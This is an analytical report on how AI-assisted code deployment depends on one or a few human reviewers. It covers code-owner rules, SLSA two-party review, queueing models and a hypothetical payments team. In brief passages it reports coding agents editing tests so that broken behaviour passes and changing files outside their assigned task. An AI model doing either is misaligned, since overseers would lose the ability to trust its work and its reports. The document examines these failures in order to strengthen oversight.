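# Single points of failure in human review of AI-assisted code deployment

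## The last human check before code goes live

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. A light, tool-based form of the practice has become the norm in both open-source and commercial software, according to *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study of Google. Since 2025, AI tools have come to write much of the code under review. Approval still rests mostly with people, often one experienced engineer per change.

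An AI-assisted change is a change to code or a running system that an AI tool wrote, partly wrote or advised on. An engineer who only took the tool's advice still typed the change and probably understands it, but one who handed over the whole task may never have read the result.

### From prompt to running service

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants the checkout to give returning customers a discount. She describes the job to a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs. The agent finds the pricing code, adds the discount, writes some tests and runs them. All of this happens in a separate working copy of the code, so customers can't notice anything yet.

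She then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. (Meta calls it a diff.) The record usually names her as the author even if she typed none of it. Opening the request sets off automated checks. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical ones: searching for leftover to-do notes, checking formatting, and testing that the new code works and doesn't break the rest of the application. Some organisations add automated review, in which software, including AI models, examines the change and may have the power to block it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that a Claude reviewer there checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge.

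Next, a person chosen by the author or a tool reviews the change. Some parts of a codebase have a code owner, a person or group that must approve every change to that part. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author revises the code or passes the comments back to her agent. This repeats until the reviewer accepts or refuses the change. The final reviewer is the person who makes the last human decision to approve the change before it goes further. Reid points out in *Modern code review*, his notes on the Google study, that changes at Google often have only one reviewer, while most other processes use two. Reliance on a single reviewer therefore predates AI-written code.

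Merging adds the change to the shared codebase. Deployment puts it into the running service, which may happen minutes or weeks later. Careful teams deploy in stages. They give the new version to a small share of users, watch error rates and sales figures, and widen the release if nothing looks odd. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of the service and how many users a faulty change can harm. If the figures go wrong, the team can revert the change by making another that undoes it. These checks come after the final reviewer, but they catch only problems that affect something the team measures.

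### What review is for, and what a reviewer can see

Code review began as a much more laborious, formal process. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM set out planning, preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up, which together took up to three percent of a project's total effort, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts. Modern review is informal, frequent and done through a software tool. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) draws on earlier research to list many things people expect of review, including finding defects, improving the code, spreading knowledge through the team and sharing ownership of what the team has built.

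Developers say they review code mainly to find defects, but defects rank lower among the things reviewers write about. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, classified hundreds of review comments by hand, and found that the comments concerned defects less than people expected. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites another Microsoft study in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. *The End of Code Review* uses these findings to argue that human inspection is obsolete. That conclusion is too hasty, because the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. If most changes are sound, even a perfect reviewer would write mostly about naming and style.

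The other purposes of review also affect safety, though more slowly. When team members read each other's changes, several people know how the checkout works when it breaks at night. Review also establishes who is responsible for a change. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026) bases its whole argument on this responsibility. It argues that if machines cannot be responsible for what they produce, people have to understand it, and the people responsible for it will remain the slow step.

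The reviewer sees only the lines that the change adds and removes, the author's description, the test results and any comments from automated review. She does not see the program running. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, standard tools do not show which other parts of the system depend on the altered lines or what the change will do when it executes, so reviewers rely on intuition and partial knowledge. Consistent with this, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that understanding the code is the main difficulty developers report.

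Some of the information the reviewer needs is missing from the pull request. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 40% said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time, and 25% said they lacked the author's reasoning that often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke something in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

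### Three ways to be a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, because nothing else does its job. The only power line into a server room is an example. A final reviewer can be a single point of failure in three ways, which people often confuse.

The simplest failure is that the reviewer reads the change, misses a defect and approves it. The reviewer is a single point of failure only if no later check would stop the defect, and that depends on the defect. If an online shop's new discount feature crashes, the staged release exposes the problem quickly, and the team reverts the change after a few hundred customers see an error page. If the feature instead applies the discount twice to anyone who pays with a gift card, every page loads and the charts look normal, so the shop loses money until an accountant notices.

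The tests that ran before the reviewer looked may not help her much. When one model writes both the discount code and its tests, it can build the same misreading of the request into each, and the tests then pass because they repeat the mistake. Engineers call it a correlated miss when two checks overlook a defect for the same reason, and the second check then adds less than it seems to. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) warns of a cruder version, in which an agent changes how a program behaves and then "fixes" the test.

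Review can fail without any error of judgement. If the reviewer is on holiday or has forty requests waiting, changes either wait or get less scrutiny. Waiting is mostly safe for a new feature, but it can also delay an urgent security fix. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, many of which nobody will be able to merge because the surrounding code has changed. Reduced scrutiny is harder to spot from outside, because an approval after ten seconds can look the same in the log as one after an hour's reading.

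Review can also fail when an author or manager pressures the reviewer, when someone disguises a harmful change as a routine one, or when a person with the right permissions merges without waiting. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said of hurried authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Another question found that 15% had requests they wanted to review merged without them at least half the time, though the survey found no clear change in how often this happened since AI-assisted authoring began.

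These failures make each other worse (an overloaded reviewer misses more defects), but they need different remedies. A more skilled reviewer will miss fewer defects, but her skill doesn't help when she is away or when a colleague merges without asking for review. If the organisation sends her every risky change because she is its best reviewer, it makes the overload worse.

### What changes when a model writes the code

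Google and Anthropic both report that AI now writes most of their new code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and considers the figure conservative. Its later stock-market prospectus says Claude wrote over 90% of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics.

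Companies that sell AI coding tools reported all of these figures themselves, using measures that do not match. The figures are enough to establish that a model now writes most of the new code at some large software companies, but they do not show how much of that code a person has read. Pichai's phrase covers only approval, and a person can approve code without reading it.

The most obvious consequence is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Osmani argues that review used to keep up more or less by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a few paragraphs. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck inside the company, and the load on each reviewer has grown elsewhere too.

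AI assistance also changes the author's role, which is less obvious but probably more important for the final reviewer. An engineer who wrote a change by hand had to think it through, however badly, so the reviewer was the second person to consider it. With an AI-assisted change, the reviewer may be the first. Osmani quotes a developer who said that reviewing an agent's work made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The agent may have weighed alternatives, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the code exists, so the reviewer has to guess at it. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common since AI-assisted authoring, while 26% said they had become less common. In those cases, the author's understanding no longer serves as an informal check before review, so a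 good deal more depends on the reviewer, whose formal duties have not changed.

In the same survey, however, 47% of respondents said they saw descriptions without the needed context less often than before, and only 20% said they saw them more often. Respondents also reported no clear change in how often they lacked the reasoning they needed to review well. AI authorship has therefore not stripped pull requests of their explanations, since models write descriptions readily. But a fluent description is weaker evidence that any person understood the change when a model wrote it.

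Reviewers are also losing other cues about which code to read closely. They have long read trusted colleagues' work more lightly, and tidy code was one sign of a careful author. Models produce tidy code by default, even when it is wrong. One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said that every request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", which reviewers with long queues can't provide. In addition, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they saw it less often. Such code passes its tests, and catching it takes knowledge of the surrounding system.

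### What the evidence has to settle

Organizations already differ on whether humans must review code. StrongDM, a company that has built an agent-driven software factory, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from OWASP, a software-security body, and Debian, the Linux distribution, require human review of every pull request, as Newman and colleagues report. An obviously appealing compromise is to let AI tools write the code and have a senior engineer approve it before it goes live. Disputed press reports attribute such a rule to Amazon.

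The case for requiring a senior engineer to do the final review is that subtle faults take deep knowledge of a system to spot, and senior engineers have that knowledge. But there are few of them, they have other work, and the rule makes them review all the AI-generated code. Both arguments are reasonable, but whether a senior final reviewer makes deployment safer, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

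Judging how much a senior reviewer adds requires a comparison with the alternatives. The reviewer may well be better than no review at all but add little beyond what a competent peer, or automated review followed by a cautious staged release, would provide. It also requires the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of defective changes the reviewer stops, measured on AI-assisted changes and at the thirtieth request of the day as well as the first. An organisation cannot calculate that rate from its records alone, because they include the defects that a reviewer stopped and those that later broke something, but not those still in the code.

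## Rules and habits that concentrate approval in a few people

An approval rule typically requires one signature from a list of people, and the list shrinks each time the organisation adds a condition. If the approver must be senior, know that part of the code and not have written the change, there may be only one engineer who can sign, even when each condition alone leaves four or five.

### Code owners

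On GitHub, a team lists its code owners in a text file. Each line pairs part of the codebase with the people or groups who own it, and the team can require an owner's approval before a merge. One owner's approval is enough, even if the line names several. If two lines cover the same file, the later one applies. A later line added to protect the payments code therefore replaces the general list of owners for that code, usually with a shorter one.

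Teams adopt code owners because the rule sends each change to somebody who knows the code it touches. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a set of voluntary recommendations, warns that coding agents routinely alter files outside their assigned task, such as build settings, unrelated tests and the files that fix which versions of outside packages a program uses. A reviewer who has read the description looks for the change it describes and misses the rest. OWASP calls this the most common way that review fails with coding agents, though it gives no figures to support the ranking. It therefore recommends requiring particular reviewers for sensitive files, including deployment scripts and the agents' standing instructions.

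This advice is sensible, but it will send more work to very few people. A mid-sized company may have two engineers who look after its build pipeline. If agents keep editing the pipeline's settings while doing other jobs, those two must approve a growing number of changes whose purpose has nothing to do with the pipeline. Authors who haven't read the agent's work won't know to remove these stray edits before asking for review.

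Google applies two rules to code changes, according to the 2018 case study of the company. Every directory has owners, one of whom must approve changes to it. Someone certified in "readability" for the programming language must also have written or reviewed the change. The ownership rule brings in knowledge of the system, and the readability rule keeps the style consistent across a huge codebase. Two reviewers can satisfy the rules between them, but asking one person who satisfies both takes less effort. If a directory has four owners and only one is certified in its language, authors without the certificate will tend to ask her every time.

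### Separation of duties and two-party review

Companies that handle money often add a rule called separation of duties, which bars the person who writes a change to a payment system from approving or releasing it. Accountants used the principle long before software existed, to stop one employee from both requesting and authorising a payment. It guards against fraud and, to some extent, against an honest author's blind spots. It also leaves fewer people who can approve each change, so in a team with two payments experts, each has to approve the other's changes.

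Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security standard, extends the idea to software of any kind. Its top level for source code requires two-party review. SLSA (2025), reporting on a drafting session that April, described the requirement as controversial within the SLSA community, which had earlier postponed it for lack of agreement. The drafters brought it back because their threat analysis showed that two-party review was the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code. To lighten the burden, they suggested that reviews focus on security and ignore trivia such as variable names.

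Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, two or more "trusted persons" must now agree to a change before it enters a protected part of the codebase. Either the uploader and the reviewer must be two different trusted persons, or two different trusted persons must review the change. Under the first option, "two-party" means one reviewer. That is enough for the stated purpose of preventing anyone from changing the software alone, since a malicious engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because the standard doesn't require a second reviewer who could catch a defect the first one misses.

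Approval has to cover the final version of a change, so someone must also review any revisions the author makes during review. An AI agent can produce a new version within minutes of each comment, and every version goes back to the same reviewer. If an organisation switches off the review control while that reviewer is away and merges code in the meantime, it breaks its record of continuous enforcement and has to restart the record from a later version of the code.

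### Whether an AI agent can be the second party

Anthropic's automated reviewer could supply neither of the two approvals under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. SLSA classes automation separately, as a "trusted robot". An earlier draft of its source requirements defined this as automation that the organisation authorised to propose "and/or approve" changes. The current definition omits "and/or approve" and specifies that the robot acts in explicitly defined contexts.

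An agent might still get code in without two human approvals, because the standard lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates outside packages, and bots that move code between repositories. These bots do narrow, predictable jobs, so a general coding agent fits the category badly. The standard also requires that no one person be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. An engineer who prompts an agent doesn't alter the agent's own code, but she largely decides what it writes. However, the organisation grants the exemption, so it decides how broadly to interpret the category.

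A more ordinary problem is whose account uploads the code. If an engineer uploads an agent's work under her own account, she counts as one of the two trusted persons even if she hasn't read the code, and only one colleague has to approve it. If the agent uploads the same work under its own account, two humans must review it, because the agent isn't a trusted person. The engineer who prompted it could be one of them, but she would at least have to record a review. A company that cares how many people read its AI-written code should therefore check which account its agents use. Public statements rarely give this much detail. Google's, for example, doesn't specify whether one or two engineers approve each AI-generated change.

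### Projects with one active maintainer

Large enterprises turn on two-party review early, but small projects can find it very hard, and it is impossible for a project with only one trusted person. SLSA therefore requires it only at its highest source level, so that a project with a single maintainer can reach the first three levels without it.

A steady flow of outside contributions doesn't solve the problem, because the standard's definitions let outsiders propose and review changes but not approve them. When the maintainer accepts an outsider's fix, only one trusted person has agreed to it, and nobody else has to look at the fixes she writes herself.

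A project can have a long list of contributors and still have no deputy for its maintainer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Pinto and colleagues on popular GitHub projects, in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors but wrote under 2% of the commits (individual recorded changes). Most of these casual contributors probably don't know the project well enough to judge someone else's work on it. Promoting one of them would give the power to merge to someone the maintainer barely knows.

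### What OWASP and Debian require of a human

OWASP and Debian both want a human to review AI-assisted work and take responsibility for it, but neither says that this human must be someone other than the author. Newman and colleagues claim that both organisations require human review of every pull request, which is stronger than what either wrote.

OWASP recommends that every AI-generated change have a human owner and that a developer explicitly approve it before merging. The approval is meant to confirm that the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and an AI reviewer's approval is no substitute. OWASP's reason is that the developer who accepts and commits the code is accountable for it. It also recommends recording which developer approved each change and which tool and model produced it. An engineer who prompts an agent, reads the result carefully and approves it herself appears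 to satisfy all of these recommendations.

Debian decided its position on generative AI in a vote that closed on 28 August 2026. The ballot in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) had eight proposals, ranging from a complete ban to permission with conditions. Under the winning proposal, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted output before submitting it, and says that blindly uploading such output is inconsistent with its established practices. It encourages contributors to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. Debian reasons that it already holds contributors responsible for what they submit, and that their choice of tool changes neither the responsibility nor the standard.

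The effect on reviewers got more attention in the losing proposals. According to the proposed ban, newcomers who submit AI output for review strain the reviewer and can burn her out, and newcomers who depend on AI don't learn the work, so they can't replace her when she leaves. If that is right, AI use increases the load on a project's few experts and also cuts off the supply of new ones. This argument is not Debian's stated view. The ban needed a three-to-one majority, but only 144 voters ranked it above "none of the above", while 257 ranked it below.

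Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a Debian developer who uploads a package for someone else still works from the change itself, with no assurance about whether a person or a model wrote it.

Rules of this kind are common among projects that have an AI policy, though most projects seem not to have one. Hora and Robbes, as reported by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. That requirement is broad, and in many projects an author could meet it by vouching for her own submission. The author is the single point of failure if no second person has to read the change.

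### Seniority, and experts nobody can replace

Some organisations require approval from an engineer at or above a certain grade, as disputed press reports say Amazon did. The rule relies on senior engineers' knowledge of the system. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed thought subtly wrong AI-written code was a bigger problem when the author lacked that knowledge, as junior engineers and visitors from other teams often do.

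Job grade is a poor measure of how well a reviewer knows a particular system, because it reflects general experience. A very senior engineer who has never worked on payments satisfies a rule requiring senior approval, but can't properly review payments code. Engineers who want a real review will go to the senior engineer who has worked on payments, and there may be only one.

In the same study, one interviewee, a software engineer with 16 years' experience, reported reviewing about 100 pull requests a week in six to ten hours, or roughly four to six minutes each. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show the average load, because the researchers sought out busy reviewers, starting with the developers who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories. But an ordinary approval rule would not prevent or even flag such a load.

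Old systems come to depend on a few experts even when no rule requires it. Interviewees said that AI tools miss context more often in legacy code, where newer and older ways of doing the same thing sit side by side and only some of them are still correct. The experts know which ones are correct, but that knowledge isn't written down. Automated review doesn't relieve them much because it lacks the same knowledge. Of the developers who answered, 32% said that at least half the time AI review gave wrong feedback because it lacked unwritten facts about the project. Writing those facts down would help, and 40% had done this or seen colleagues do it, but the experts have to find time for it while they have reviews waiting.

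Reviewing also makes her more of an expert. One interviewee called code review his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. Colleagues who don't review that code learn less about it, so the gap between them and her widens each month. Rising volume can speed this up. In one survey, 30% of respondents said they had coped by narrowing the part of the codebase they review. This is a rational way for each reviewer to protect her attention, but if everyone does it, fewer people will know any given part.

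### How requests keep reaching the same person

When several people could approve a change, someone or something has to pick one. At large companies, a recommendation tool often does this. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes Meta's older tool, whose designers wanted to shorten waiting times and so trained it to predict who would act on a change. Anyone who had taken any action on a past change counted as a correct answer, whether they had left detailed comments or just clicked approve. According to the paper, this can give too much weight to availability and past patterns of assignment.

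A hypothetical case shows how such a tool can reinforce its own suggestions. Two engineers are equally qualified, but one has handled six of the last ten requests, so the tool ranks her first. If authors accept the top suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise choose between the two at random, she will receive about 90% of the next batch. The tool then uses that batch as further evidence for ranking her first. In a real company, the effect may be much weaker, depending on how often authors override the tool and whether it accounts for reviewers' workloads.

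Meta's newer tool for risky changes looks for expertise instead. It scores candidates on their experience with the files, their history with the author, and their recent comments and reviews, with older activity counting for less. This should at least find better-informed reviewers, and later trials at Meta tested whether it improves review. But the tool gives a small bonus to people who reliably respond when asked and a small penalty to those who often decline, so experts who respond reliably are more likely to be asked again.

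Colleagues produce a similar effect without any software. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, Gergely relays second-hand accounts of developers who approve a change if the AI reviewer has raised nothing serious, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded. These accounts are anecdotal, but the incentive is clear. Developers in a hurry will pick a reviewer who approves quickly, and those worried about a change will pick one who reads carefully, so the careful reviewer ends up with the changes that take longest to review.

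Output targets discourage other developers from helping the main reviewer. One developer told Newman and colleagues that performance reviews seemed to value targets such as the need "to merge 3 PRs a week". Another said that leaders assume AI has made the work fast and that the time spent on reviewing is "not factored into anything". Under such a target, an hour spent reviewing a colleague's change does not count towards it and delays the reviewer's own changes. Somebody still has to approve every change that does count. Only 27% of respondents had seen management encourage or reward reviewing as a response to these problems.

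### Twelve engineers, four approvers and one payments expert

A hypothetical team of twelve runs the online shop with the new discount feature. Under its written policy, any of four senior engineers, Priya, Tom, Wei and Carla, can approve a change. Each team member has a target of three merged changes a week, so the team needs 36 approvals a week. An even split gives each approver nine, which looks manageable.

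After an error in customer refunds last year, the team added a line to its code-owners file that gave the payments code to Priya and Tom. The line replaced the general list, so Wei and Carla can no longer approve changes there, even though the policy provides for four approvers. Tom has since moved to the shop's mobile app and hasn't worked on payments for eighteen months. He is still on the list but passes those requests to Priya, so in practice she is the only approver.

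Of the 36 weekly changes, twelve touch payments. Priya writes three of those and reviews the other nine. The four approvers each review six of the remaining 24. Priya therefore reviews fifteen changes a week, while Wei and Carla review six each. If coding agents double everyone's output and the proportions stay the same, Priya will have thirty to review, but a manager who divides the total by four will think she has eighteen.

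Separation of duties forbids Priya to approve her own three changes, so Tom is the only person the file allows to approve them. He trusts her, no longer knows the code, and has nine reviews to do that week, including hers. Priya is the team's only payments expert, so the quarter of payments changes that she writes are not reviewed by anyone else who knows the code. If an agent wrote them and she was in a rush, they may not have been properly read by anyone who knows the code.

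Then Priya goes on holiday, and the gift-card version of the discount comes up for review. The team can wait for her, ask an administrator to switch off the rule, or ask Tom. The sale starts on Friday, so they ask Tom. He checks that the tests pass and approves the change, and customers who pay by gift card start getting the discount twice. The log records that a senior engineer who owns the code and didn't write the change approved it before it merged, so the team has followed all its rules.

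## What reliability and queueing theory predict

The payments code had two listed approvers, but a change needed approval from only one of them. The second approver therefore gave the team someone else to ask, but didn't add a second review. Reliability theory, which engineers use to calculate how often a system fails from how often its parts fail, treats a backup reviewer and a second review as separate benefits. Queueing theory covers what happens when changes arrive faster than people can read them.

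### How many defects escape

In its simplest form the calculation is:

escaped defects = changes × defect share × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 2% of them defective, and one reviewer who detects 60% of defects. She stops 12 of the 20 defective changes, and 8 escape. A second reviewer with the same detection rate, whose misses are independent of hers, would stop 60% of those 8 and leave 3.2. If he instead misses 70% of the defects she missed, 5.6 escape, and he has spent as much time as she did to stop 2.4.

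Two reviewers can miss this many of the same defects without thinking alike. Suppose five of the 20 defects are invisible from the pull request, perhaps because they depend on how another service handles gift cards. The first reviewer's 12 catches then come from the 15 visible defects, so she finds 80% of them. An equally good colleague finds 80% of the three visible defects she missed. That leaves 0.6 visible defects and the five invisible ones, or 5.6 again. A third reviewer reduces the total to about 5.1, and adding more reviewers can't get it below five. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, allows for a floor of this kind, made up of errors that reading can't remove.

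A check that draws on different information can catch more than a second reviewer. If a staged release exposed half of the five invisible defects and no others, 5.5 defects would escape, slightly fewer than with the second reviewer. For the same reason, an AI reviewer that resembles the AI author is a weaker check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the two share weaknesses, their errors become correlated, and verification can appear stable while it gets worse.

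### When a second reviewer makes both less careful

Two reviewers may each be less careful because they expect the other to catch defects. If their misses are still independent, the pair misses (1 − detection rate)² of the defects, while one careful reviewer misses 40%. Adding the second reviewer therefore does net harm only if each person's detection rate falls from 60% to below about 37% (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4), a loss of more than a third. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the defects the first misses, the threshold is about 43%.

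*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models how far team members would relax if they acted purely in their own interest. All members suffer the same punishment if an error gets through, but each has to make their own effort to stay vigilant. Adding a member makes everyone else's vigilance less necessary, so every individual's miss rate rises. The team as a whole improves only if a 1% rise in a member's miss rate cuts the marginal effort of being careful by more than 1%.

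Cheng's condition implies that adding a second reviewer makes a change no safer if each extra minute of reading removes the same fraction of the remaining misses, which is one of Bartolucci and Vivo's assumptions. This ignores the floor and treats time as the only burden on reviewers. Two people who each read for half an hour then catch as much as one person who reads for an hour, and self-interested reviewers will cut their reading by exactly that much. In the illustration, one reviewer who catches 60% is replaced by two who each catch 37%, or about 60% together. Most engineers care about more than avoiding punishment, so this is a warning about incentives rather than a forecast of how reviewers will behave.

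### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

The best-known argument against redundancy comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts in which he describes three ways this could happen.

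Redundancy can backfire through common-mode error, in which a fault in one part disables all the others. Sagan's example assumes that 40% of jet-engine failures also destroy the plane's other engines. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the plane can fly on one, the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. In code review, the closest equivalent is an attacker taking over an approver's account. If any approver can release a change alone, each additional approver gives attackers another account to target.

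Sagan calls the relaxing of effort "social shirking". The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. He argues that this happened before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster in 1986. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that a secondary O-ring backed up the primary seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. An engineer who submits an agent's work unread because a senior colleague will look at it takes the same kind of risk. If such habits raise the defect share in the illustration from 2% to 3%, the reviewer's detection rate must rise from 60% to 73% to keep the number of escapes at eight.

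Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but objected that nobody had public data on how much. In Sagan's shirking example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's combined effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed only the size of the reduction, to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness, and the force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that.

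Even in Sagan's harsher version, adding a second code reviewer helps. If a lone reviewer stops 60% of defects and each added reviewer lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers together stop about 70%, three stop 66% and four stop 48%. The case against adding a third or fourth reviewer is much stronger than the case against a second because each reduces the total.

Bunn also argued that people can be more effective in larger groups. Guards who would run if they expected to lose may fight if they have enough colleagues. A reviewer facing an impatient author may also find it easier to refuse approval if a colleague will back her up. A larger guard force can also use a two-person rule, so that no insider acts alone.

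Other replies disputed how Sagan had framed the problem. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and distinguished failures that spread from one part to another from failures with a common outside cause. In code review, a failure spreads when a colleague's approval makes the next reader skim, and has a common cause when a misleading description fools both readers. Hiding the first approval from the second reader would help only with failures that spread. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, recounts that Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to Tom, who was on the payments list although he no longer knew the code.

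Ghaffarzadegan then simulated all three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security fall as guards were added, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the fall. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall as guards were added, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. Because the simulation's rules were Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they can produce the predicted result but doesn't test whether real guards behave that way.

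### Either approver, or both

Suppose two approvers are each available 90% of the time, independently of each other. If either can approve, at least one is available 99% of the time, but only one person reads each change, so review catches no more defects than it would with a single approver. If both must approve, both read each change, but they are available together only 81% of the time. The last column below assumes that everyone is present and that each person can review ten changes a day.

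| Rule | Time when approval is possible | Defects that escape, out of 20 | Changes the group can review in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 8 | 10 |
| Either of two | 99% | 8 | 20 |
| Both of two | 81% | 3.2 to 5.6 | 10 |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3.2 to 5.6 | 15 |

Policy writers confuse these rules partly because "two approvers" describes both of the middle rows. The usual engineering intuition about redundancy is also misleading here. In an example by Jonathan Bendor that Farnam Street quotes, a car has two independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Either circuit can stop the car, so the brakes fail completely only one time in a hundred. On a typical list of code owners, however, either person can let the change through. Two code owners provide this kind of protection only if both must approve, so that either can stop the change.

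Letting either of two reviewers approve a change can even reduce detection, because code authors choose whom to ask. If the second reviewer stops only 20% of defects and everyone in a hurry goes to him, the number of defects that escape approaches 16 of every 20.

The availability figures are optimistic too, because two payments engineers may take the same week off or spend the same night repairing the same outage. Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about replicated computer systems, lists conditions that redundancy must meet before it improves availability. One is that the system can reliably detect which of its parts are healthy. A code-owners file doesn't meet that condition because it lists names without recording who still knows the code. Another is that the system can run in a degraded mode. A rule requiring both approvals has no such mode unless somebody can waive it, and then an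 attacker or a rushed manager can use the waiver too.

### How long changes wait

An approver who is at her desk with forty requests ahead of yours is not available in any useful sense. Bartolucci and Vivo model the scarce reviewers in an organisation as one server with a queue. The queue is stable only if review work arrives more slowly, on average, than the reviewers can do it. If arrivals are random and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), the average time from request to decision is:

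mean time in system = 1 / (changes she can review per day − changes arriving per day)

A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day takes half a day on average to return each one when 8 arrive daily, and two days when 9.5 arrive. At 10 arrivals a day, the average grows without limit because she has no spare capacity to clear a backlog. A team may get little warning, because at 5 arrivals a day the average is a fifth of a day and review feels quick. If coding agents then double everyone's output, she is at her limit.

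More variation in review times makes the wait longer, even if the average review time stays the same. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the wait before reading starts is proportional to 1 + c², where c² measures how much review times vary and equals 1 when they are exponentially distributed. If a few enormous changes raise c² to 3, the average total time for waiting and review at 8 arrivals a day rises from half a day to 0.9 days.

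Sharing a queue reduces this delay. If two reviewers have separate queues and each receives 8 changes a day, a change takes half a day on average. If they draw the same 16 changes from one queue, the average falls to 0.28 days, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. At 19 changes a day, sharing cuts the average from two days to about one. At 20, the shared queue grows without limit, as separate queues would, because sharing adds no capacity.

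These gains require that either person can review any change, which was not true of Priya and Tom. They also require that one approval is enough. If both reviewers must approve all 16 daily changes, each can read only 10 and falls another 6 behind every day. Requiring two approvals can therefore be unworkable with the people available, even if it improves detection in theory.

Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the load keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares reviewers' capacity with their load, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each needs. Doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year, and by one year if it doubles annually. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, which take submissions from anyone. Open-source projects are similar, but a company can tell its own engineers to slow down. *The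 Final Bottleneck* argues that once input exceeds throughput, only limiting or shedding work keeps a system operating. It describes one project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust.

### Keeping pace by reading less

The formula predicts an endlessly growing queue, but a reviewer can avoid it by reading faster. Suppose arrivals double from 8 to 16 a day, and she halves her reading time per review, which raises her capacity to 20 a day. Her average turnaround falls to a quarter of a day, shorter than before the increase. But if each minute of reading catches the same fraction of the remaining defects, her detection rate drops from 60% to 37%.

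The team now produces 2,000 changes in the time it used to take to produce 1,000, and 40 of the 2,000 are defective. The reviewer catches about 15 of these and misses 25, up from 8 before. At her old detection rate she would have missed 16, so hurried reading accounts for about nine of the 25. A manager who looks at the records will see faster approvals and more defects caught in review (15 instead of 12), although the number of missed defects has tripled.

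Some evidence from outside software suggests that tighter time limits make reviewers more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more and weaker patents.

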